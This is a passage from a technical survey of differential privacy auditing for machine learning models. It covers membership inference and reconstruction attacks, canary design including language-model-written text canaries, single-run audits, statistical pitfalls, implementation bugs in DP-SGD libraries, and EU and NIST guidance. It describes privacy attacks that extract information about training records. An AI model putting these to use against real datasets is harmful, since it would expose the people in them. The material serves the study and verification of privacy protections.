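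Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) proved in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* that for averages of normally distributed data, only the releases just before and just after the record's arrival matter. The best attack's success depends on the number of new records and how unusual the target record is, not on how many versions the hospital has released.

They extended the idea to models trained with DP-SGD. An attacker with the weights checks whether the change between two versions points along the target record's gradient, after allowing for how ordinary gradients vary. An attacker without the weights compares the model's loss on the record before and after the update. In audits of a simple clothing-photo classifier, only the attack on the weights still gave a bound above zero as the number of released versions grew. The bound was tighter when the auditor knew when the canary had entered,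 and it varied strongly with the entry date the auditor chose.

An outside attacker may also know the date, for example from the time of a hospital stay. An audit of only the latest version can therefore understate what someone who kept earlier versions could learn.

### Errors that invalidate an audit

Choosing the threshold on the same runs that supply the counts makes the lower bound too high. A 95% bound is wrong at most 5% of the time if the threshold is fixed in advance. If a tester tries many thresholds and reports the highest bound, that bound is partly due to chance and can be wrong more often. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a bound obtained this way is technically invalid, but they followed the common practice, as did Annamalai and De Cristofaro. They argued that with Gaussian noise and enough observations, every threshold gives about the same bound. This is less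 reassuring with 100 models on each side.

Michel and colleagues choose a small set of thresholds using separate runs, then apply a stricter confidence level to the bound from each. With ten thresholds and an overall error rate of 5%, each bound may be wrong at most 0.5% of the time, so the tester can report the highest one without exceeding the overall rate.

Leaving out the confidence limits can be worse. In Nasr and colleagues' 2021 test of the weakest attacker, a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2% would give a naive ε of 2.1, compared with the 0.31 they reported. With no false positives, the naive estimate is infinite. Reporting only the highest result from several audits also inflates the estimate. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained only the last layer of a model, the highest audited ε in five repetitions was 1.37 for a proven ε of 1 and 4.28 for a proven ε of 4. Taken alone, these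 results would suggest that the privacy guarantee had failed, but the averages were 0.67 and 3.64, and the researchers attributed the high values to random variation.

A canary that never affects the model also makes an audit meaningless. Modi and colleagues built a version of DP-SGD that regularly discards the records that look most unusual, such as those with the largest gradients. They showed that this leaves the proven ε unchanged, but the audited ε fell to almost zero for many standard canaries because the algorithm had discarded them. Discarding records may protect against known attacks, but an audit with a discarded canary doesn't measure the risk to a patient whose record is slightly less unusual and stays in the training data. Modi and colleagues therefore checked the other records, and found none as exposed as a standard canary in ordinary DP-SGD.

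Finally, the audit and the proof must use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Modi and colleagues count two datasets as neighbours if one has an extra record, whereas Jagielski and colleagues require one record to have been replaced by another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a proven ε of 4 for adding or removing a record guarantees only an ε of 8 for replacing one, with a larger δ. An audited ε of 6 from replacing a record would therefore not violate that guarantee, but it would disprove a claimed ε of 4 for replacement.

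## Auditing within a single training run

An audit that requires thousands of training runs is impractical for a model that takes weeks to train. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to get a valid lower bound on ε from a single run by testing many canaries in that run, rather than one canary across many runs.

### Many coin flips, one model

The audit has six steps.

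1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries, say 1,000.
2. The auditor flips a fair coin for each canary and adds it to the training data only if the coin lands heads.
3. The auditor trains one model on the ordinary records and the chosen canaries.
4. The auditor gives each canary a score, such as the model's loss on it with the sign reversed.
5. The auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
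6. The auditor counts the correct guesses and calculates the smallest ε compatible with that count.

All the scores come from the same model, so the canaries can affect one another's scores. The multi-run audit's statistics assume independent models, so they don't apply here. Steinke and colleagues' proof still holds because it requires only that the coin flips be independent.

Each canary is included in the training data independently with probability 1/2. When δ = 0, differential privacy makes any trained model at most e^ε times as probable with a canary as without it, and vice versa. Given the model, the odds for or against the canary having been included are therefore at most e^ε to 1, so a guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4. This limit holds regardless of which other canaries were included, so an auditor who makes 100 guesses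 can do no better than 100 independent flips of a coin that lands heads with that probability.

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. Setting e^ε/(1 + e^ε) equal to 0.9 gives a naive estimate for ε of ln 9, or about 2.2, but this doesn't account for luck. If each guess had only an 83.6% chance of being right, the auditor would still get 90 or more right 5% of the time, so the 95% lower bound on ε is ln(0.836/0.164), or about 1.6. If all 100 guesses had been right, the bound would have been about 3.5, slightly more than a multi-run audit can certify with 200 trained models and the general inequality.

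### Why the bound is loose

The method is nearly exact for some algorithms. If an algorithm with ε = 4 reveals each canary's coin flip with the same 98.2% reliability, 10,000 guesses give a lower bound of 3.87. DP-SGD instead adds Gaussian noise, which leaves most canaries ambiguous and reveals only a few.

Steinke and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated canaries. Each canary's score is +1 or −1, depending on its coin flip, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The proven ε is 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. Their best lower bound was 2.675, from 1,510 guesses, 1,439 of them correct. Making more guesses lowers accuracy because the auditor has to include less certain cases, while making fewer raises accuracy but gives chance a larger role in the result.

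Allowing for δ weakens the audit more than the size of δ suggests. With 100,000 canaries and δ = 0.00001, an algorithm may fully reveal one canary per run on average. A contrived algorithm could reveal none in 95% of runs and about 20 in the other 5%. An auditor who wants 95% confidence must therefore allow for about 20 correct guesses that come from δ alone, although DP-SGD is very unlikely to behave this way.

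Steinke and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 classifier using 5,000 canaries and an attacker who sees every update and can insert gradients. The audited ε was 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proven values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Nasr and colleagues' earlier two-run audit reached 5.8 at a proven ε of 8, using the curve specific to DP-SGD.

### Using the shape of the noise

In *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) use a single-run audit to test a whole privacy curve, which limits the TPR at every FPR, instead of one pair of ε and δ. The auditor starts with a family of candidate curves, usually the Gaussian ones, and rejects each curve under which it would be very unlikely to make as many correct guesses as it did. The audited ε comes from the most private curve that remains. In a variant, the auditor trains on one canary from each pair and then guesses which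 one was used.

This approach still turns every score into a guess, which discards how high or low the score was. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores. Its auditor measures how strongly each training step's noisy update points in a canary's direction, then adds up the results. For canaries left out of training, the total is Gaussian noise. For those included, the total also contains the canary's own contributions, and over thousands of steps it is still very close to Gaussian. The auditor estimates the mean and standard deviation of each group, finds the range of values compatible with the data at 95% confidence, and reports the smallest ε in that range.

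Agrawal and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a claimed ε of 8, including some trained with deliberate errors in the code.

| Training code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual gradient limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
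| Records sampled twice as often as planned | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit detects an error if its lower bound exceeds 8. The new method detected all three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method detected two, and the original method detected none. The new method also got a tighter bound from 100 canaries than the others did from nearly 2,500.

The improvement depends on a strong attacker and on assumptions about the scores. The auditor sees every update and inserts canaries that each have a nonzero gradient at only one weight. Ordinary records must also contribute almost nothing to that weight, which Agrawal and colleagues confirmed for their model. These conditions suit a developer checking DP-SGD code, but a hospital that wants to know what an outsider could learn from the finished model needs a different test.

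The guess-based methods are also prone to the threshold-selection error from the previous section, because researchers have usually tried several numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, recalculated the published results with valid methods. At a proven ε of 1, Steinke and colleagues' bound fell by 34% and Mahloujifar and colleagues' by 33%. At a proven ε of 8, the bounds fell by 13% and 15%, respectively. The remedies for multi-run audits also work here, using a separate half of the canaries instead of separate runs.

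### Choosing the canaries

When the auditor sees only the finished model, the choice of canaries largely determines the result. Steinke and colleagues tried ordinary test images and mislabelled ones as canaries. A small number of canaries gave too little evidence for a high bound, but the model apparently couldn't memorise them all when there were many. Adding more ordinary training images also weakened the audit considerably. Neither problem arose when the auditor inserted gradients and saw every update.

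*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that designs canary images. It trains a small model, calculates how changing each pixel of each canary would alter the trained model's behaviour, and adjusts the pixels to make membership easier to guess. In some settings, the optimised canaries more than doubled the audited ε compared with standard ones. Although the small model was trained without differential privacy, the canaries also worked on larger models trained with DP-SGD, so an auditor can prepare them without access to the target model.

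Canaries in the same run can also make one another harder to detect, as similar records did in the privacy onion experiments. If two canaries are alike, training on one lowers the model's loss on both, so the auditor may wrongly guess that the model was trained on both. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) identifies this interference as the main barrier to single-run audits.

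Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, choose canaries that are easy to detect and interfere little with each other. Their method, IBIS, estimates how much each training record affects the model's score on that record and on others. It starts with the record that has the largest effect on its own score, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of this effect to the strongest interference from the records already chosen. It then adjusts the chosen images to make them easier to detect while keeping the network's internal representations of them as unrelated as possible.

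IBIS gave better membership results than earlier ways of designing canaries and needed up to 100 times less computation. Searching for canaries can otherwise take enough computation to cancel the savings from training only once. For models trained with DP-SGD, however, IBIS's results were within one standard deviation of those from Boglioni and colleagues' canaries, so its main benefit there is that it needs less computation.

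### Canaries written by a language model

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, look for text canaries that are unusual enough to stand out but normal enough for the model to learn. Random tokens are easy to tell apart from real data, but a model with a small adapter may be unable to memorise them. Ordinary emails are easy to learn, but each one has little distinct effect on the model.

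The Google researchers ask a language model to write the canaries at a high temperature. Temperature controls how closely a model follows its own probabilities when it picks each token. If it would normally pick one word 90% of the time and another 10%, a temperature of 2 changes the split to 75% and 25%. The text usually keeps its grammar and general sense but contains many unlikely word choices.

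They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on emails from the energy company Enron. An instruction-following version of the same model wrote the canaries at temperatures from 0.8 to 3. They put 3,000 canaries in the training data and used another 3,000 from the same source as controls. The baselines included random tokens, unused Enron emails, real openings with generated endings, and a pair of rare tokens repeated 30 times.

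Mitchell and colleagues ran two attacks on the first 60 tokens of each canary.

- The membership attack is the reference attack, with the original model as the reference. The researchers convert the separation between inserted and control canaries into μ, the single number used in Gaussian differential privacy. With 3,000 canaries in each group, perfect separation gives a μ of 7.17.
- The reconstruction attack gives the model the first 50 tokens and asks for the next 10. It succeeds if the answer is within a chosen number of token edits of the original, from zero to five. The score is the number of successes on inserted canaries minus the number on controls, so lucky completions of predictable text don't count as leakage.

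High-temperature canaries produced significantly stronger signals than the baselines in both attacks. The reported μ is the highest value over many thresholds, and most of the models had no differential privacy guarantee, so it is best read as a measure for comparing canaries and models, not as a certified lower bound.

The best temperature depended on the LoRA adapter's rank, a setting that affects its size. As the rank rose, the most memorable canaries were increasingly random ones. At any given rank, reconstruction worked best with more predictable canaries than membership inference did. Testing only one kind of canary can therefore underestimate the leakage. For example, if a hospital audits a small adapter using strings of random characters, a low score may show only that the adapter couldn't learn such strings.

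### Auditing synthetic data

The hospital might keep its model private and release artificial discharge letters that the model has written. These letters may still reveal information about the training data, though no more than the model would. Earlier audits looked for artificial texts that resembled a canary, or counted how often the canary's pairs of neighbouring tokens appeared. Such audits can miss a canary that slightly changes the wording of thousands of letters without appearing in any of them.

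Mitchell and colleagues' audit collects these small effects by training another model.

1. The tester fine-tunes a model on real data with canaries, then uses it to generate the synthetic dataset.
2. The tester fine-tunes an auxiliary model on the synthetic dataset alone.
3. The tester runs the membership and reconstruction attacks on the auxiliary model, using the original canaries and controls.

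If the auxiliary model gives the inserted canaries higher probabilities than the controls, information about them must have passed through the synthetic data. This audit was significantly more sensitive than the earlier methods for every type of canary. It also tests the exact dataset the hospital plans to publish and doesn't require generating many others for comparison. The same attacks also work on the original model, so the hospital can see how much leakage it avoids by releasing only the letters.

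### Canaries in a model that will be released

Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting canaries in the same training run that produces the released model, so that the audit covers that model and the hospital avoids paying for a second run. This is reasonable when the canaries are invented, harmless and similar to real data. High-temperature canaries meet these conditions because the tester can write them without seeing any patient's letter and can inspect every one. The tester can also insert copies of a canary to measure how much a secret leaks when it appears in several records, which would be dangerous to try with a real patient's data.

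Canaries reduced accuracy slightly in the image experiments. At ε = 8, Steinke and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was 76% accurate with canaries and 78% without them, and Agrawal and colleagues lost about one percentage point with 5,000 canaries. Canaries can also replace real data. Mitchell and colleagues removed one email from the training set for each canary they inserted. If the auditor uses real records as canaries instead, the coin flips exclude about half of them from training.

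Those averages are not enough to justify inserting canaries in a medical model. Thousands of mislabelled X-rays would teach a pneumonia classifier wrong diagnoses, and the harm could fall on unusual patients without much change in overall accuracy. The hospital should instead insert the canaries in a separate run with identical settings. This doubles the compute needed for training, and the audit then tests the training procedure instead of the particular model that doctors will use.

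### Audits with no training run

A regulator or outside researcher usually can't insert anything into a company's training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for this case that uses records known to be in the training data and others known to be outside it. If the developer held out a random test set, the single-run method applies directly. Otherwise the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the model, the problem that undermined many membership tests on language models.

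An audit that compared books published before 2020 with books published after 2023 could even report leakage from a model that always produces the same output and therefore has an ε of zero.

Cebere and colleagues take their remedy from medical research. When scientists can't assign treatments at random, they estimate how likely each patient was to receive one. Similarly, the auditor estimates each record's propensity score, which is the probability that the record is a member given only its content. Das and colleagues measure the same kind of signal with their blind attacks.

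One correction treats the difference between the groups as a separate source of leakage and removes it from the total. If both sources follow Gaussian curves, the squares of their μ values add, as they do for two training steps. If the auditor's guesses imply a total μ of 2.5 and the content alone accounts for 2.0, the model's share is √(2.5² − 2.0²), or 1.5. This correction can understate the model's leakage when the groups differ greatly.

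The other correction adjusts each guess separately. If a book has a 90% chance of being a member judging from its content, a correct guess of "in" is weak evidence of leakage. At ε = 1, the probability that the guess is right can be as high as 96% for this book, compared with 73% for a book with a 50% chance of being a member. Correct guesses about books with chances near 50% are therefore much stronger evidence of leakage.

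Cebere and colleagues tested the corrections on a simple noisy sum, on CIFAR-10 classifiers with artificial images as non-members, and on a small GPT-2 model with generated text as non-members. Ignoring the differences could produce invalid bounds. The corrected bounds remained valid and were above zero for both the image and text models.

The result depends on how well the auditor estimates the propensity scores. If the estimate misses a difference between the groups, the audit will count that difference as leakage from the model. Cebere and colleagues include the uncertainty of the estimate in the bound and provide a test for rejecting poor estimates. The audit also needs members and non-members that overlap in content. On a test set like WikiMIA, where a blind classifier found nearly all the members, there would be little overlap for measuring the model's own leakage.

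## What audits and privacy proofs each establish

A privacy proof covers every possible attack, while an audit covers only the attack that the tester ran. The true ε of a training algorithm is the smallest one for which the guarantee holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every test on the resulting model. Apart from the small chance of error that an audit's confidence limits allow,

audited ε ≤ true ε ≤ proven ε.

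An audit can disprove a privacy claim, because the claim covers every case and a single counterexample refutes it. It can't certify the claim, because there are always datasets, records and tests that nobody has tried. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) notes that if its own canary had failed to expose the model, that would not have confirmed the model's privacy.

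### Explaining a low audited ε

Suppose the hospital's pneumonia model has a proven ε of 8 at δ = 0.00001. An auditor trains 200 models with a canary X-ray and 200 without it, looks only at the finished models, and gets an audited ε of 1.2. The true ε could be anywhere from 1.2 to 8. The gap has five possible causes, and several may apply at once.

| Possible explanation | Experiment that tests it | Result that supports it |
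|---|---|---|
| The accounting is loose | Recalculate the proven ε from the same noise, sampling rate and number of steps with a tighter method | The proven ε falls |
| There are too few models | Run the same statistics on simulated scores from an algorithm with a true ε of 8 | The simulated audit also gives a low ε |
| The attack is weak | Score the same 400 models with a stronger attack | The audited ε rises |
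| The canary is hard to detect, or the data hides it | Retrain with a canary designed to stand out, or with simpler ordinary records | The audited ε rises |
| The attacker sees less than the proof assumes | Let the auditor see every update and insert gradients | The audited ε rises towards 8 only with this extra access |

The auditor should start with the accounting and the simulation, which need no training. For an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise and has a true ε of 8, the best possible attack has a TPR of about 35% at an FPR of 2%. With 200 models on each side, that is about 70 true positives and 4 false positives. The lower 95% confidence limit on the TPR is 28.4% and the upper limit on the FPR is 5.0%, so the general inequality gives an audited ε of ln(28.4/5.0), or about 1.7. The hospital's 1.2 is therefore not far below what a perfect attack would typically have produced. The same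 counts give an audited ε of about 4.7 if the auditor assumes the Gaussian curve.

Loose accounting can also create a large gap between the proven ε and the measured leakage. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) compared ways of adding up privacy loss over many training steps. A logistic regression model with a proven ε of 10 under a modern method had about the same accuracy and leakage as one with a proven ε of 500 under simple addition.

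Only the experiment with the more powerful attacker shows whether the gap between the audited and proven ε depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues' audits came close to the proven ε only when the attacker had nearly all the powers the proof allows. A hospital that found the same pattern would know that the proof is nearly exact for an attacker who watches the training, but not how much protection comes from releasing only the finished model.

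### How the gap narrowed

Jayaraman and Evans trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on 10,000 photographs or shopping records, with ε between 0.01 and 1,000. They attacked the models with a loss threshold and with a shadow-model attack that used five shadow models. They reported a "huge gap" between the guarantees and the measured leakage. For the logistic regression on photographs, the attacker's advantage never exceeded about 0.10, even at an ε of 1,000.

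Part of this gap came from comparing the advantage with a limit of e^ε − 1, which passes 1 at an ε of about 0.7 and rules out nothing beyond that. When δ = 0, a tighter limit is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.999 at ε = 8.

The results also depended on the model and the attack. When Jayaraman and Evans trained the logistic regression without noise, only 56% of the people the attack flagged were members, so there was little leakage to detect. The neural network had memorised its photographs and was 100% accurate on training images but 17% accurate on new ones. The loss threshold had an advantage of 0.40 against a private version of this network with an ε of 1,000. An audit therefore needs an unprotected model as a control. If the attack fails against that model too, its failure against the private one is not evidence that the noise helped.

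Michel and colleagues say that the gaps in the 2019 study were five- to tenfold, and that later work reduced them by using purpose-built canaries and access to each step's gradients. Modi and colleagues say the best of these audits come within about 30% of the proven ε.

### A filter that lowers only the audited ε

Almost all of those nearly exact audits tested DP-SGD. Modi and colleagues' filtered version of DP-SGD has the same proven ε, but its audited ε is close to zero in many tests. After each pass through the image data, the filter scores every record, for example by the largest component of its gradient, and discards the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes, it removes 8% to 10% of the training images.

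The proof still holds because a record's score depends only on that record and the current private model. Suppose Ms. K's unusual X-ray is among the five that the filter discards. If she had not taken part, the filter would have discarded the X-ray of the next patient in the ranking instead. The filtered datasets with and without her participation therefore still differ by exactly one record, the other patient's. The proof for ordinary DP-SGD then applies to the next training steps, so the proven ε does not change.

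The table shows the audited ε of small image classifiers with a proven ε of 10. Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without it.

| Canary | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image along the direction in which the data varies least | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Image altered to make the model misclassify it | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
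| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |

Accuracy on new images fell by less than one percentage point in each of these tests. The result has two readings.

On an optimistic reading, the filtered algorithm is safer against an attacker who can only supply ordinary images and see the finished model. Modi and colleagues tried to design an image that would evade the filter and still be easy to detect. Their best attempts lasted an average of about 17 of the 100 passes before the filter discarded them. The longest-lasting one gave an audited ε of 1.96 without the filter and 0 with it.

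The pessimistic reading is that the leakage remains and current audits can't find it. A standard audit plants one conspicuous record, which is the kind of record the filter removes, so we would expect an audited ε near zero under either reading. Modi and colleagues defeated the filter by inserting gradients directly. In one attack, they inserted 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to avoid removal, and the audited ε for the whole group was 27.26 with or without the filter. In another, they inserted two groups of gradients that cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the group's audited ε from 4.43 to 27.26. They couldn't reproduce this second attack with real inputs because they couldn't control how large the gradients would be.

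The filter does not reliably protect against attackers who can insert gradients, and it can increase leakage to them. Whether it protects against attackers who see only the finished model is an open question.

Modi and colleagues nevertheless argue that designers should try to lower the audited ε as well as the proven one. Attackers usually see less than the proof assumes, and a developer can enforce this by keeping intermediate models secret. In a decade of research, no algorithm has achieved a better trade-off between proven ε and accuracy than DP-SGD. A shared target would also give auditors a reason to develop tests for other algorithms. If those tests kept failing to find more leakage than the target allows, theorists would have a specific guarantee to try to prove.

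Designers may learn to pass the known tests, as the makers of earlier heuristic defences did. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that the audited ε can change as attacks improve and is not a guarantee. Their filter is safer than those defences because the proven ε still holds if the filter fails. The hospital could use it, but should present only the proven ε as its guarantee. It should also check the model's accuracy on rare conditions, since the filter removes the records of the most unusual patients. Modi and colleagues found the harm to accuracy mild when minority groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

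### Errors that audits have found

Audits have been most decisive when they contradicted a claim. Tramèr and colleagues tested backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD whose published code trained a digit classifier to 98.9% accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the previous state of the art. Their canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The attack flagged 4,922 of 100,000 models trained with the canary and 174 of 100,000 trained without it. At the resulting FPR of 0.17%, the claimed ε allows a TPR of about 0.2%, but the measured TPR was 4.9%. The audited ε was 2.79, with a chance of error below one in ten billion. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight GPU-hours, would have been enough to refute the claim.

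The error arose because the software averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 records, which made each record's gradient 4,096 times smaller before the software limited its size. The software then set the noise as if this limit were also 4,096 times smaller, so it added only 1/4,096 of the noise needed. The developers acknowledged the error. Adding the right amount of noise made the model much less accurate.

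A tester can locate such an error with Cebere and colleagues' method, which compares two runs on neighbouring datasets. The second run reuses each noise-adding step's output from the first. If anything outside those steps still differs between the runs, private data has bypassed the noise. If the input to a noise-adding step differs by more than the software assumes, the noise is too small.

This method found several kinds of error. SmartNoise cut off extreme values but then calculated its result from the original data, so one extreme record could change the result without limit. At one setting, Synthcity added no noise at all. Diffprivlib took the list of possible classes from the private data, so a hospital model's list of diagnoses could reveal that at least one patient had a rare disease. The checks found nothing wrong in several other libraries, including OpenDP and JAX Privacy, but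 Cebere and colleagues caution that a clean result covers only the datasets and parts of the code tested.

Sometimes a privacy proof covers a different algorithm from the one the program runs. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual proof covers the noisy sum of the gradients, but many programs then divide this sum by the expected batch size. Dividing by a fixed number would not weaken the guarantee, but the expected batch size depends on the number of records, so it changes when a record is added or removed.

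Suppose a training set has 1,000 records without one person's and 1,001 with it. The noise in the update is then about 0.1% smaller if that person's record is included. In a model with 10 million weights, an attacker who can subtract everyone's gradients from an update can estimate the size of the noise to within about 0.02%, which is precise enough to detect the difference. Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as the number of weights grows. They audited single training steps of four published methods on small datasets, and the leakage exceeded the usual guarantee in all four. Three of the methods use Opacus, Meta's library for private training.

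Cebere and colleagues found the same dependence in Opacus, but describe it as a violation for small datasets that shrinks as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues analyzed recent Opacus versions and found that, even for large datasets, the guarantee can be much weaker than claimed. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the divisor in advance, without using the private data.

### What a correct proof leaves out

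Even when the proof and the code are both correct, the proven ε and δ apply only to the unit the proof covers. Suppose the hospital proves an ε of 2 and a δ of 0.00001 for each X-ray, and Ms. K contributed five. The general rule for groups of records multiplies her ε by five, to 10, and raises her δ to about 0.03, though DP-SGD's own privacy curve may give tighter bounds. Because the bounds grow with the number of records, the audited ε of 27.26 for 500 inserted gradients doesn't contradict the proven ε of 10 for one record.

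A patient-level privacy guarantee doesn't cover facts about a patient that appear in other people's records. If a patient's phone number also appears in her husband's discharge letter, the model could learn it from that letter even if the hospital removed all her own records from the training data. Removing duplicates before training reduces this risk, but the privacy proof doesn't measure that risk.

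The proven ε may also be too large to limit membership inference much. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Ms. K is in the training data. If δ is negligible, a model with an ε of 1 can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. At an ε of 8, the limit is about 97%. Hospitals may have to accept an ε that large to get a useful model. Modi and colleagues cite results in which the best private image classifiers reached about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to exceed 80%. Non-private models exceed 99%.

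Jayaraman and Evans note that researchers haven't agreed on the value of ε above which the guarantee becomes meaningless. That value depends on the secret, since an ε of 8 still makes a long random number very hard to reconstruct. Noise can also help when the guarantee is meaningless, as the earlier comparison of defences found. Jayaraman and Evans cite an extreme case where training with an ε of one billion stopped the extraction of planted secrets.

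### What a report should state

An audited ε is hard to interpret without the conditions of the test. The table uses invented entries to show how the hospital could report the audit described above.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Proven ε of 8 at δ = 0.00001 for adding or removing one X-ray |
| Training | Software version, noise level, number of steps, random selection of each batch, accounting method |
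| Threat model | The attacker knows all the other records and sees the finished model's confidence scores |
| Attack | Threshold on the canary's loss, chosen using separate models |
| Records | One mislabelled X-ray, chosen before the audit |
| Result | Audited ε of 1.2 at 95% confidence, from 200 models with the canary and 200 without, using the general inequality |
| Baseline | Half of the models contain the canary, so guessing is right 50% of the time |
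| Controls | Audited ε of 3.9 for models trained without noise, and 1.7 for simulated scores with a true ε of 8 |

The controls show that the attack works on unprotected models and that the audit couldn't have confirmed an ε of 8. When an audit uses real records instead of canaries, the baseline should be the best guess an attacker could make without the model.

The entry on batches matters because many developers shuffle the data and split it into batches, but calculate ε as if each record were selected independently at random at every step. Modi and colleagues describe this as common practice, although the formula for independent selection doesn't formally apply to shuffled batches. If the hospital did this, it should call its ε an estimate rather than a proven bound.

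### What regulators ask for

In the EU, attack results can affect whether data protection law applies to a model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, so an anonymous model falls outside it. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, when and how a model can count as anonymous. The EDPB (2024) responded in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

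Varytimidou explains in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous and left authorities to assess each case. In slides from April 2025, the EDPB (2025) states that for a model to be anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data used to create it, either directly from the model or through queries.

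The slides also list evidence that authorities should consider, including the choice and preparation of the training data, the training method, measures that limit the outputs, internal or external audits, and documentation. The attacks to test include membership and attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the regurgitation of training text.

Extracting patients' data from the hospital's model would be strong evidence that the model isn't anonymous. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence that it is, because the failure doesn't put an upper limit on the chance of extraction. A privacy proof can provide that limit if the hospital uses the reconstruction limits described earlier to convert its ε into a chance of extraction.

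The relevant US guidance is NIST Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST published the final version on 6 March 2025 and withdrew the December 2023 draft, so reports should cite the final text. Near and colleagues arrange the factors to check in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes organisations make when putting the mathematics into practice.

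NIST says its guidelines should help organisations assess vendors' claims, such as a promise that software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy doesn't support that promise, because any ε above zero lets an attacker learn something about whether a person's record is there. A buyer should ask the vendor for the ε and δ, the unit they protect, and the audits that tested the software.
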